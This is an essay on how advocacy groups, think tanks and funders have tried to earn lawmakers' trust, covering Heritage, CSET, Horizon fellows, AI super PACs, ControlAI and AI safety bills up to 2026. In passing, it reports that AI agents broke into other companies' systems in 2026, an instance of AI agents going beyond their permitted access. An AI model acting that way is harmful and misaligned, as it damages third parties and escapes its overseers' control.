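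The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, started in 1973 with $250,000 from the brewer Joseph Coors. Its founders, Paul Weyrich and Edwin Feulner, were Republican congressional aides. They liked to tell how they received an established think tank's study of a supersonic airliner the day after Congress voted on the plane. Heritage wrote short papers and tried to deliver them before Congress voted on an issue. Feulner also ran the staff of a group of conservative House members in the mid-1970s, so Heritage had a ready audience.

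Heritage's best-known success came after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election, when it gave his transition team *Mandate for Leadership*, a plan of about 1,100 pages for the new administration. Heritage published the plan in January 1981, and Reagan handed out copies to his cabinet. By Heritage's own count, the administration carried out or began about 60 percent of the recommendations within a year. That count overstates Heritage's influence, because Reagan had campaigned on many of the same ideas. The administration also hired several of the contributors, which is better evidence of trust.

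Heritage spent much of the nearly eight years between its first large gift and *Mandate* waiting for an election. Republicans were the minority in both chambers throughout, so even members who trusted Heritage could do little with its advice. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that credibility takes long to build.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) moved much faster. Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that CSET received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research arm. By June 2019, its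 director of strategy, Helen Toner, was testifying to a commission that advises Congress on China.

Testimony is better evidence that a group has access to legislators than that legislators believe what it says. But the government was interested in CSET's papers, and it soon hired some of the center's staff too. Matheny went to work at the White House in 2021, as did Saif Khan, who had studied export controls on chip-making equipment at CSET.

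Remco Zwetsloot, who helped launch CSET, described its hiring in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Many applicants knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, and he called hiring them "really risky". It was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. The center was therefore paying partly for reputations its staff had earned elsewhere, and it also had Georgetown's name. The same $55 million might have bought much less credibility for unknown researchers without a university behind them.

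Open Philanthropy also funded institutions that had earned trust decades earlier. In April 2023 it granted $5.5 million to RAND, a large policy research organization that Matheny by then led, to study risks from advanced AI. That month RAND's Jeff Alstott wrote that he had shown a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report", but his employer's name probably helped persuade staffers to consider it. In September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND told Politico that the grants had not influenced its recommendations.

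### When the donor fails

Guarding Against Pandemics, a lobbying group founded in 2020, depended on a donor whose funding did not last. Its founder, Gabe Bankman-Fried, had been a junior aide to Representative Sean Casten. His brother Sam, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supplied the money. The group hired lobbyists, bought a $3.3 million town house a few blocks from the Capitol, and asked Congress for $30 billion to prepare for the next pandemic. According to the Washington Post, the brothers spent at least $70 million on pandemic research, campaign donations and related projects in little over a year.

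The money got the group plenty of meetings. Early versions of President Biden's main spending bill included billions for pandemic preparedness, but the version that became law in August 2022 did not. The bill shrank for reasons that had little to do with the group, so the outcome is weak evidence about whether anyone believed its lobbyists.

Sam Bankman-Fried also financed a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former CSET researcher running in a Democratic House primary in Oregon. This was the most Bankman-Fried's network spent on any campaign. Flynn got about half as many votes as Andrea Salinas, who won the primary and then the seat in Congress.

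FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. Gabe Bankman-Fried resigned from the group, politicians hurried to give away his brother's donations, and the group lost nearly all its influence. Nothing it had told Congress about pandemics had turned out to be false, but even an aide who had checked its claims would have been embarrassed to be seen relying on it.

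CSET had much the same weakness, since nearly all its money came from Open Philanthropy, but that donor stayed solvent and out of court. CSET may also have been better placed to survive a scandal, because it belonged to a university and its staff had reputations of their own.

### Paying for staff inside government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses donors' money to put technical experts into government offices. In the Southern state's briefing experiment, an intern working inside the legislature seemed to influence members more than an outside advocate did. If that result holds elsewhere, placing an expert in a government office may be more useful than hiring another lobbyist.

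The program began inside Open Philanthropy because Zwetsloot, who designed it, had never run a nonprofit. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a grant record from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, puts the cost of the 2022 cohort at $2,869,940. Horizon then became a separate organization. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) explains how the next cohort will work:

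- From January to March 2027, fellows train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works and how to write memos, then spend a weekend in Washington.
- In April and May, they choose which offices, agencies or think tanks to approach. Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews.
- From about the summer, Horizon pays them while the host directs their work, usually for a year with a possible second term.

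Horizon pays fellows a base salary of $130,000, up from the $105,000 most received in 2023. Junior fellows get $78,000 and may work only at think tanks. A new senior grade pays $190,000 or more. Everyone also gets $20,000 toward benefits and professional development, so an ordinary fellow costs Horizon about $150,000 a year before training and overheads.

Horizon finds a host for nearly every fellow, and most fellows get several offers. These offers aren't strong evidence of trust, because the office gets an expert for free. It is better evidence when an office hires a fellow after the fellowship ends, because the office then has to pay. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its AI fellow full-time. Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government roles, though some would have found such jobs without it, since the program selects capable people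 who want them.

### The dispute over Horizon's funding

Politico made Horizon's funding a public issue in October 2023. It reported that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed requiring companies to get a license to build advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic.

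Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has an interest, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Open Philanthropy's network would steer lawmakers toward speculative catastrophes and away from harms such as bias and loss of privacy. She also thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it.

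Zwetsloot replied that the program was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. He didn't answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson denied that its grants had a financial motive. Moskovitz pledged to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

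Moskovitz's pledge weakens the complaint about profit but doesn't address the one about agenda, because a donor who wants nothing for himself can still want Congress to worry about one danger more than another. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document that Politico found listed people concerned about global catastrophic risks among the applicants the program was open to. The document also said the program valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so it did not amount to a test of belief, though applicants could still have guessed which views would be welcome.

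Politico had much better evidence of where the fellows worked than of what they changed. Heinrich's office said senior aides supervised its fellow, and Young's said its fellow did little on AI. Blumenthal's wouldn't say whether its fellow had helped with the licensing plan. Fortune (2023) soon wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". That overstates the secrecy, since Horizon listed its fellows and their backgrounds on its website. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the House's ethics office, made a narrower point. He wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from, because Horizon's name concealed Open Philanthropy's role in paying for them.

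Horizon did broaden its funding. By November 2023 it had added the Lonsdale and Amado family funds, and Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that it would refuse money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a summary of tax filings, counts $30.1 million from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. Another $14 million came through National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money from other donors, so the public can't see who all of Horizon's funders are.

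Criticism of Horizon's funding doesn't seem to have put many offices off. According to a Horizon job advertisement that MisuJob reposted, the program has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing 35 more in 2026, its largest cohort. In 2025 the Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*).

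However, the article revived the complaint for conservative readers. It tied Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Many of its members fear catastrophe from AI. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office wouldn't say whether the fellow had worked on it. Senators included the bill in their version of the annual defense act, but the final law left it out, so even an ally with a fellow on staff couldn't guarantee that the bill would become law.

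Companies adopted the method too. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia helped pay for a separate group of congressional AI fellows run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. An aide who distrusts Horizon because of its funders has at least as much reason to distrust that program.

Congress could settle part of the argument by requiring disclosure. Stretton's organization, POGO, found that the Senate has disclosure rules for outside fellows but the House has no way of tracking who pays for them. Fellows who named their ultimate donors on arrival would probably gain some trust, and aides would be less likely to first learn about those donors from a hostile article.

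### Training staff who already have the boss's trust

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) took a cheaper approach, training conservatives who already work in policy. FAI advertises its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* as an eight-week, part-time course for 20 people, who keep their jobs. The first cohort finished in July 2025, and by late 2026 FAI was advertising a *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* in the same format.

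Horizon fellows usually arrive with expertise and have to earn an office's trust, while aides who take FAI's course already have that trust and need the expertise. Eight weeks of evening sessions may teach an aide enough to notice when a lobbyist is avoiding a question. FAI doesn't pay the aide's salary, which makes the conflict of interest smaller, but some remains because FAI picks the speakers and has its own policy views. FAI also helps run a network for more senior people, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer.

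The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) existed for years under another name, so it isn't a newcomer, and it has influential friends in the Trump administration. In its update for late 2025, it listed the energy secretary and the Federal Communications Commission chairman among the guests at its gala and declared that "the scrappy outsider phase is over". An AI risk group that copied the course without those connections might struggle to fill 20 places. R Street also runs an AI course for congressional staff, so such courses don't depend on one organization.

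Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute thinks privately funded fellowships are useful on the whole, but he asked Transformer why Congress relies on outsiders for expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Similarly, Zwetsloot has said he hopes programs like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

### The 2026 elections

Far more AI money went into elections than into fellowships. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) traced two super PAC networks. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. Public First, which supports tighter regulation, followed a few months later to oppose it. Its founders, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, are former House members, so it too began with people some legislators already knew. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to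 a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law. Leading the Future opposed him and Public First's side supported him. The $21.3 million would have covered the pay and stipends of about 140 Horizon fellows for a year. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

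After that, the industry's networks became more cautious. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races and had $34 million left. Just 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the networks had realized how much voters disliked data centers and feared for their jobs.

Most of the Republicans that AI super PACs backed in November lost, and their biggest general election bet failed in South Carolina, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races they had spent money on that were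 called by the next morning. Crypto accounted for roughly $170 million of the combined $250 million, so this count mostly reflects that industry's results, not AI's.

Public First's explanation isn't the only one. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that opposition to data centers helped shape some key races. But Democrats won control of Congress, so a super PAC that backed Republicans in close districts could have lost most of those races even if AI had not influenced voters.

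### Pressure and belief

Some AI safety advocates also tried threats. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported that Guardrails Action had warned politicians in a letter to expect "active, mobilized opposition" if they didn't commit to safety regulations. The letter became public on October 7, less than four weeks before the election. The same day, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that the super PAC Guardrails Alliance was targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts.

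A threat like this can change what a candidate does without changing what she believes. She may promise to support safety rules because she fears losing votes, but still think the danger is exaggerated. Once elected, she has a reason to look for the weakest bill that keeps her promise. The threat also gives her no new reason to believe what the group says an AI system can do.

Pressure can still get a legislator's attention, which matters when an aide has half an hour a year for a proposal. A member who expects questions about AI at every town hall will tell her aide to learn about it. The aide will then call somebody, though perhaps not the group that made the threat. Bores's remark fits this pattern, but he was describing a race he lost, and anger about data centers was drawing attention to AI anyway.

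Fear can also make politicians avoid a subject. Common Dreams' "F*ck the Consultants" (2026) quoted a complaint that candidates were staying silent on AI "for fear of unleashing attack ads" from industry super PACs. If both sides threaten the same candidate, silence may seem safest.

Threats also need to be credible, and election results make their credibility unusually easy to check. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, attributes much of the super PACs' leverage to lawmakers' fear of their dominance. Fairshake, the crypto network whose methods Leading the Future copied, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, so an aide who looks only at the overall success rate will fear the network more than she should.

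A failed attack can leave a group worse off than no attack, because the group will later need a meeting with someone it tried to keep out of Congress. Fairshake's side spent $10.3 million trying to defeat Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary, and she won the seat in November.

Campaign spending seems likely to hurt a group's standing with the other party, but this is harder to establish because nobody has asked staff about these groups before and after an election. Partisan labels already affect which sources aides use, and a Republican who receives a threat from progressive groups may conclude that AI safety is a Democratic cause. Public First's affiliated nonprofit evidently saw a need to win over the right, and in July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to increase conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15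 million conservative AI project*).

Two months later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the same newspaper, questioned the independence of organizations that warn about AI because of who funds them. A research institute that buys no advertisements can face the same questions if it shares a donor with a super PAC. Keeping the research and campaign arms legally separate satisfies tax law, but an aide may still regard them as one source with one agenda.

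### What money can and can't hurry

The cases differ too much for a fair statistical comparison, but their timing is suggestive.

| Organization | Early money | Main purchase | Early sign of reliance | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation, 1973 | $250,000 | Short papers by people who knew Congress | Reagan's team used its plan in 1981 | Still operating; Donald Trump disowned its latest plan in 2024, then appointed several contributors |
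| CSET, 2019 | $55 million | Former officials and researchers | White House jobs for its staff by 2021 | Still operating |
| Guarding Against Pandemics, 2020 | Bankman-Fried money | Lobbyists, with allied campaign spending | None clear | Lost its donor in 2022 |
| Horizon, 2022 | $2.9 million | Fellows' pay and training | A Senate committee had hired a fellow by October 2023 | Larger cohorts, recurring disputes over funding |
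| Leading the Future, 2025 | Money from OpenAI's president and investors | Election advertising | None clear | Heavy losses in November 2026 |

CSET and Horizon both spent money on expertise that officials could use, and both earned signs of trust within about two years. CSET hired people whom officials already trusted, and Horizon placed skilled people where an aide could judge their work every day. A well-funded group can also answer more questions, which gives it more chances to be right in front of the same aide. In the counting example, making claims more often cut the wait from years to weeks.

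A donor can't let anyone check a 2028 forecast sooner, or give an aide more time to read. More money from one source may even make trust slower to build, because it gives the aide more reason to suspect a fixed agenda. The trust a group gains by hiring also belongs largely to the people it hires. Matheny's reputation went with him when he left CSET, but by then CSET had published enough for readers to judge it by its work.

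These examples probably make money look more effective than it is, because successful organizations are easier to find than failed ones. Before Heritage, Coors had funded the Analysis and Research Association, which few people now remember. Suppose donors launch 100 well-funded groups and 20 of them quickly earn lawmakers' trust. If a researcher years later finds 18 of the successes but only 16 of the 80 failures, more than half the groups in her study will be successes, although the true rate was one in five.

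Guarding Against Pandemics is easy to find because its donor's fraud was reported around the world. Most failures attract less attention. The Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025 after its funding ran out, left lobbying reports and published work. A group that spent a donor's $2 million on meetings, persuaded nobody and shut down may have left only an expired website.

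## AI risk groups that started without connections, 2023 to 2026

Some groups have tried to persuade lawmakers about AI risk without tens of millions of dollars, a university's name or former officials on staff. A few published detailed accounts of their meetings, which show roughly how fast legislators and aides began to use their help. The groups wrote most of these accounts themselves, sometimes while asking for donations, and outsiders have checked very few of the claims.

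### Two months of cold emails

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings about AI risk with congressional staffers. He was working on policy projects at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had little political experience beyond student organizations. This account comes from *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written dialogue between Wasil and an interviewer, hath.

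Wasil first sought advice from 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance. Several encouraged him, but one prominent person told him not to go. He sent a short email to staffers who covered technology, and more of them replied than he expected. Most of those he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who are more junior.

ChatGPT was about six months old, and staffers wanted someone to answer basic questions, like what a large language model was. Wasil doubted that he could have got so many meetings on any other subject. He had expected staffers to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but few had firm opinions and some were already worried. But many didn't expect their boss to take up the problem and were glad that someone else was thinking about it. Only about one in ten offices was considering writing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's.

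By his count, about four staffers (three Democrats and one Republican), or 6 to 8 percent of his meetings, cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help advance a bill. A few others introduced him to a total of two members of Congress, and some sent him work their offices were drafting. Sharing a draft requires trusting the recipient not to leak it, so at least a few staffers trusted him that much within weeks of meeting him.

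Wasil's welcome may have depended partly on what he said. He mentioned loss of control over AI as one danger in a longer list and seldom made it his main point, a choice he later regretted. After the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction, which he had helped draft, he cited that too.

Staffers often asked whether he had draft legislation, but he had only a set of regulatory ideas, which grew into a paper of more than 20 pages. Halfway through the trip, he began bringing a one-page summary. He said he would bring a bill if he did it again. This fits the view that lobbyists gain influence by doing an office's work, since an aide who liked his ideas still had no bill to give her boss.

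### The Center for AI Policy

Wasil introduced several of the friendliest staffers to the founder of the Center for AI Policy, which launched in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. The center hired its first professionals that winter, lost most of the volunteers soon afterwards, and didn't reach its full staff of ten until January 2025. It averaged about six full-time workers.

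Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, described its record in a 2025 fundraising appeal, in which he wrote that the group would have to close within 30 days without new funding. He knew the record better than anyone and had a strong reason to make it look good.

He counted 406 congressional meetings in under two years and wrote that the center met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter. At that rate, 406 meetings over two years would cover only about 50 people in a Congress of 535 members, so he must have meant a short list. At Wasil's pace, one person could have held 406 meetings in 12 to 16 months. The total mainly shows that offices were still willing to meet advocates.

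The three edits are much better evidence of reliance. Green-Lowe reported that three offices accepted the center's changes to bills they were drafting. His examples included increasing a safety office's powers and keeping its officials financially independent. The members were relatively senior, but he wouldn't name them because that would be "a serious breach of DC norms". All three bills died when the Congress ended in January 2025, so the center must have won the changes within about 18 months of its launch and about a year of its first professional hires.

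If his account is right, a small group doesn't need years before an office will let it change a bill. But accepting a paragraph of bill text takes less trust than accepting a forecast, because an aide can judge the text on its merits. She mainly has to trust the group to keep the draft confidential. That confidentiality also prevents outsiders from checking his account, including donors deciding whether to fund the group for another year.

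The center's endorsements left more of a public record. It endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. Green-Lowe thought it "pretty insane" that nobody else had endorsed it. A sponsor with one endorser has no choice about whom to quote, so the listing is better evidence that the center was useful than that anyone particularly trusted it.

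Several offices also invited the center to suggest AI safety measures for the annual defense and spending bills, and it submitted fifteen. Such an invitation is a better sign of credibility than a meeting the center had asked for. Green-Lowe concluded that the center had quickly built "relatively firm political connections", and that the same staffers would ask its advice if they considered strong legislation after a "warning shot".

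A former employee was less sure, and wrote after the closure that nobody really knew what impact the center had made. Both could be right, because an aide may call a group regularly and like its people without its advice changing what her boss does. Nobody could test Green-Lowe's prediction, because the center had closed by the time AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026.

The former employee blamed the closure partly on the center's own mistakes. It had hired too quickly, placed some people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members left early, amid disagreements about how to pursue its mission. Donors' reluctance to pay for advocacy also contributed. The closure is therefore weak evidence about what legislators thought of the center, though its lack of technical expertise can't have helped its credibility with their offices on advanced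 AI.

### ControlAI's signatures

ControlAI's British campaign asked lawmakers to sign a strongly worded statement about AI and extinction, an easier request than changing a bill. Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, split roughly evenly among MPs, members of the House of Lords, and members of the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. She first looked for people with a known interest in AI, which was slow, then found that cold emails and persistent reminders worked better than she had expected. ControlAI had heard at the outset that no lawmaker would sign a statement worded so strongly, but one in three did.

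Her briefings relied mostly on the credibility of people and sources outside ControlAI. She pointed out that Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. When some parliamentarians objected that chief executives exaggerate the power of AI to attract investors, she answered by pointing to the scientists, and to employees who had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. She also quoted the British technology secretary, who had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, and she brought newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep.

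By May 2026, ControlAI counted 125 parliamentary supporters from more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, roughly one in 15 members. About a third of the first 70 meetings had produced a supporter, or about 23 in total, so around 90 further meetings had added about 100. Supporters may have outnumbered these later meetings because some meetings included several lawmakers, or because some lawmakers who first declined signed later.

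Support may have grown faster because lawmakers had come to trust ControlAI more. But AI was also in the news more, and the list of supporters was itself becoming persuasive, because an MP who sees 100 colleagues' names has less to fear from adding her own.

Signing takes little effort, so a signature after one briefing is weak evidence that the lawmaker trusts the group that asked for it. A lawmaker who signs after reading Hinton's name may be relying on Hinton. The lawmakers who accepted a meeting were probably also more open to the message than those who ignored the emails. ControlAI could measure how much the briefing adds by sending the statement and the list of names to a random half of the lawmakers it hasn't met, briefing the other half, and comparing how many sign.

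Signatories' later actions are more informative than their signatures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an outside assessment that used ControlAI's data, reports that 11 MPs sponsored an amendment that would give the government binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. The sponsors included two signatories, John McDonnell of Labour and Sir Desmond Swayne of the Conservatives. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment. About 46 of the signatories were MPs, so at most about a quarter of them sponsored it.

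McDonnell and Swayne are from opposite ends of politics, which is a good sign that the issue wasn't yet partisan. But if an endorsement carries most weight when it comes from someone near the middle of the Commons, as the model of persuasion through a single legislator suggests, ControlAI may find it easier to win support from MPs like these than to use that support to persuade others.

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group's work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Both are better evidence of influence than signatures, since parliamentary time is scarce. However, the claim that ControlAI's work led to the hearings is its own, and its leaders and several allies were among those who testified in Canada.

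### The same campaign in Washington

ControlAI took the method to the United States in mid-2025. Andrea reported that it had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March 2026. ControlAI makes an unusually large demand. It wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and won't support measures that leave the risk from superintelligence in place.

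It reports more than 100 briefings and more than 195,000 messages from constituents, but no list of American signatories like its British one. Congressional staff are often suspicious of mass emails, so the messages could do less good than one would expect from their number. A reply from an aide asking for bill text would be a better sign of progress than another thousand emails.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill is close to what ControlAI had been asking for, but nothing public shows that ControlAI advised Sanders, so its briefings may not deserve the credit. Sanders had other sources, including Hinton and Max Tegmark, whom he had invited to brief senators a week before he unveiled the bill.

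### California's second attempt

California's two big AI safety bills show what some other small groups did after losing. Scott Wiener introduced both bills, which in California makes him their author. A bill's sponsor there is an outside group that backs it and often helps write it.

The first, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and Encode Justice, a youth group. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones.

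Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead, and Wiener based much of his next bill, SB 53, on their recommendations. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected whistleblowers. It left out the outside audits and the shutdown requirement. Encode, now called Encode AI, and the Economic Security Project's California arm sponsored this bill too, joined by the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

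The sponsors and Wiener seem to have learned to ask for less and to rely on experts Newsom had chosen himself. The credibility was again borrowed, but it was more relevant to Newsom, who had to decide whether to sign. The 2024 loss evidently didn't ruin the sponsors' standing with Wiener. It is hard to tell whether they had gained any with Newsom, because SB 53 required much less of companies and Anthropic endorsed it, so he could have signed it without trusting the sponsors any more than before.

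In 2026 Newsom signed laws that revived part of the old bill in another form. They create a register of AI auditors and set up independent organizations to assess new AI models, but neither law requires a kill switch, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

### From one page to a bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took two years to turn an outline into a bill. Their one-page framework of September 2023 called for licensing advanced AI. Green-Lowe complained in 2025 that they had never turned it into legislation, and contrasted the framework with the full model bill that his center had published in April 2024. In September 2025 the senators introduced S. 2938, which would create a federal program to test and monitor advanced AI systems.

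After the break-ins of 2026, the senators pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their letter, which said the incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. By their account, the break-ins made the bill more urgent, but they had written it ten months earlier.

It isn't publicly clear who advised the senators on the framework. It came about six weeks after Amodei, Bengio and Russell testified to their subcommittee in favor of independent testing. Blumenthal's Horizon fellow may also have helped, but the hearing is the more likely influence because there is a record of what the witnesses told the senators. The witnesses' advice became urgent only after three years and a crisis.

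### What lawmakers proposed in late 2026

Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, about the AI legislation the Senate was considering. They cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers, and asked for binding safety standards, mandatory independent evaluation, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

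Several of the signatories had been working on AI bills for years. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Project Action and the Secure AI Project had each sponsored one or both of Wiener's bills under the names they signed with, and Encode AI had sponsored both. They signed alongside much older organizations known for their work on other subjects, such as Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen. An aide who has never heard of Encode AI will probably know at least one of those. ControlAI didn't sign, consistent with its policy of supporting only measures that deal with superintelligence.

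*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal bills on advanced AI by December. The table compares them with what the coalition had asked for.

| Request | FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding federal standards | No | Federal approval before release | Yes |
| Independent evaluation | By independent organizations | By independent organizations | By government evaluators inside companies |
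| Stronger state laws survive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row shows the biggest change. The June draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan's revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. The coalition got what it wanted on this point, but the letter may have made little difference, since the break-ins and an election had also happened since June.

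All three bills would also set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The Center for AI Policy's model bill had proposed something similar, with private audits backed by a small government office that could stop a release. Many others had proposed such an office, so the bills don't prove that anyone in Congress was using the center's work. But the center's main demand, which looked unrealistic in 2024, was ordinary enough two years later for several members to put their names to it.

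None of the bills is close to passing. The SAFE AI Act's only Republican backer is Celeste Maloy of Utah. Even if it became law, most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of them had reached the House floor. Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House wouldn't act before its long election recess, and President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI taking over the world as a hoax, according to Solender.

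On November 19, House members launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) lists three co-chairs and 26 founding members. Seven of the founding members are Republicans, including three from Utah. Smalley (2026) pointed out in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that this number is notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Co-chair Nathaniel Moran of Texas is also a Republican.

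The caucus plans to connect offices with outside experts and to brief members soon after an AI incident. Congressional staff have asked for a standing contact list. If the caucus keeps one, a small group on the list could reach many offices, while a group left off could find all those offices harder to reach.

### Groundwork or shock

Advocates and journalists attribute Congress's burst of activity in 2026 either to years of briefings that prepared lawmakers to act or to fear caused by the break-ins. These explanations lead to different predictions about whom lawmakers consulted.

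If groundwork was decisive, offices should have turned to groups they already knew. Members who had already studied AI should have led, using proposals that were written or nearly written. If the shock was decisive, offices should have wanted people who could explain the new danger or confirm it first-hand, including people they had never met. Many members with no record on AI should have joined in, and sponsors should have said that recent events prompted them to act.

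The sponsors' own explanations mostly support the view that the shock prompted them to act. Rep. George Whitesides' office cited the break-ins as a reason for starting the caucus. In August he and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill to track how much AI systems contribute to building their successors. Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* calls the bill a direct response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, and names no advocacy group.

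Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were also negotiating a bill that September. LaCasse reports that, according to people familiar with the talks, the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that the race to build self-improving AI could end in human extinction. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce it within a week. In December, Hashim and colleagues didn't include it among the serious bills. Coxon appears to have influenced senators within days, without years of meetings. He had given up a job at a company they had heard of, which is a hard-to-fake sign that he meant what he said.

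Sanders's private briefing fits both explanations. Hinton and Tegmark had been warning about AI for years. The third speaker, Ajeya Cotra, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so she could tell senators things that almost nobody else could.

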